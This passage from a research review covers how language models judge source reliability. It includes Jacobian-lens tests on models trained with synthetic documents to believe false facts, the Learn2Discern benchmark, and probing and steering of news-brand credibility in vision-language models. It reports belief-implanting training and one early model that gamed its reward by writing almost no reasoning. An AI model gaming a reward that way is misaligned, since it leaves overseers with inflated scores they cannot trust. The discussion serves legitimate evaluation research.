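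The Jacobian lens, another way to read activations, estimates how a middle layer's activations will affect the final layer and converts the estimate into a ranking of tokens. Sutradhar and Roger used it to test whether a model internally treats a statement as false. They counted how many of the ten highest-ranked tokens were words such as "false", "wrong" or "mistaken", or their Chinese equivalents. They included the Chinese words because the model, Qwen3-8B, works in both English and Chinese.

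These are the average counts just after the model has read a fact in the tag, for layers 16 to 28 of 36:

| Model | Fact in the tag | Falsity words in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Ordinary SDF | The false fact it was trained on | 0.006 |
| Ordinary SDF | Other false facts | 0.324 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | True | 0.010 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | False | 0.013 |

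The original model reacts to false facts, while the model trained with prompt-conditioned SDF reacts only slightly more to them than to true ones. Fine-tuning could have made the lens less reliable, but Sutradhar and Roger got similar results when they fitted a new lens to each trained model.

A low count doesn't prove belief, however. Training also lowered the count for false statements that appeared in the prompt without the tag, from 1.74 to between 0.31 and 0.34. Among the facts given to the model through prompt-conditioned SDF, the count didn't predict which ones the model would defend after being challenged twice (the correlation was 0.03).

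In a source-swap test, researchers could compare the counts for the same claim when the model had learned it from each source. They would need claims that conflict with something the model had already learned, such as a claim that gives the wrong temperature for baking a cake. The model would not have learned a different opening year for an invented museum, so the count could be low even if it had learned nothing about the museum.

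Tests like these become harder to trust if developers use them in training. Sutradhar and Roger rewarded their model for acting on a false fact without mentioning the prompt, which is also how they define belief. In one of the early versions that went wrong, the model reached a perfect belief rate by writing almost no reasoning. The Jacobian lens was not part of the reward, so it was a more independent check. Developers who train a model to favour good sources should likewise keep some sources, facts and types of test out of training.

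### Putting the sources in the prompt

Tests in the prompt take little compute and can cover many sources, but they don't measure learning. They are most useful for checking whether a model can recognise a reliable source and whether it acts on that judgement.

Ashkinaze and colleagues' benchmark, Learn2Discern, separates these two abilities. It calculates the rank correlation between a news site's reliability and how much a model changes its answer when told that the site disagrees. A score of 1 would mean that the model always changed its answer more for the more reliable site, and 0 would mean no relationship.

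A low score could mean that the model rates the sites inaccurately, or that it rates them accurately but doesn't use those ratings when it answers. To find out which, the researchers told the models to rate each site before answering again. The changes then had a correlation of 0.089 with the sites' published ratings and 0.46 with the models' own ratings. The models were therefore using their own ratings to some extent, but far from consistently, and some of those ratings were wrong.

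A model that assesses sources wrongly needs better information about them, while one that doesn't use its assessments needs to learn to apply them. Asking for a rating first improved the models' use of sources. For the two models tested, saying that a web search had confirmed the site's figure made little difference.

Guan's experiment with two village forecasters shows that a model can recognize the more reliable source but make little use of that knowledge. When asked whom to consult, all six models chose the better forecaster at least 96% of the time. Yet when the forecasters explained other natural events, Llama-3.3-70B rated the better forecaster's claims only 3.3 points more credible on a 100-point scale. Guan also switched which villager had the better record, just as sources can be swapped in training, so the names couldn't explain the results.

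A test in the prompt also needs a source that deserves no trust, because models can move towards any answer they are shown. Guo and colleagues told two small models that a source was right 0% of the time, and both still became substantially more likely to choose its answer. The models moved further towards the source when told it was right 1% of the time than when told 5%.

### Locating a preference for news brands

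In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) combined tests in the prompt with a search for where a preference arises inside vision-language models, which take in images as well as text. They made screenshots of news articles, changed only the name or logo at the top, and asked the model whether the page came from a credible source. They measured how much more probable "Yes" was than "No" as the model's answer.

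With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the answer depended heavily on the outlet. Considering only those two answers, the probability of "Yes" was about 99.8% for the *New York Times* and 1% for the *National Enquirer*. The ranking of outlets by this probability had a correlation of 0.88 with professional ratings, but with only eight outlets, the true correlation could be much lower.

This result looks very different from the weak results on Learn2Discern. One likely reason is that the model was asked directly about credibility, rather than tested on whether credibility changed its answer to another question. The outlets also included some at opposite extremes.

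Liao and Cao's experiments show how easily a probe of a model's internals can mislead. Their first probe separated more credible outlets from less credible ones perfectly at every layer, including the first, but it could do this just by recognising the outlets' names. Probes could even learn random labels for the outlets, with an average accuracy of 64%.

They therefore trained a new probe to predict credibility scores for outlets it had not seen. The probe worked best at layer 19 of 28. They also copied activations from a *Daily Mail* screenshot into the model while it processed a matching *National Enquirer* screenshot. Copying had almost no effect in the first 60% of the layers but began to change the model's judgement at layer 19. In a model from another family, the change began at about the same relative depth.

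To check that the model used this information, they shifted its activations in the direction associated with low credibility whenever a trusted outlet appeared. This reduced how far the outlets overrode the evidence in an article by 41%. Instructing the model to judge by the evidence and ignore the outlet reduced it by 89%, but reveals less about where the preference arises.

In five of the seven models tested, the outlet's name affected an article's credibility more than the quality of its evidence did. Citing an authority within the article had little effect in any of the seven. This may help explain why famous names made no difference in *Believe It or Not*, which changed the people and institutions mentioned in its documents. A source-swap test on a large model should therefore name the publisher at the top of each document.

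Researchers could also repeat that test while suppressing the credibility signal during training. If the gap between the sources disappeared, the signal that the model uses to judge a source in its prompt would also be affecting how much it learns from that source.
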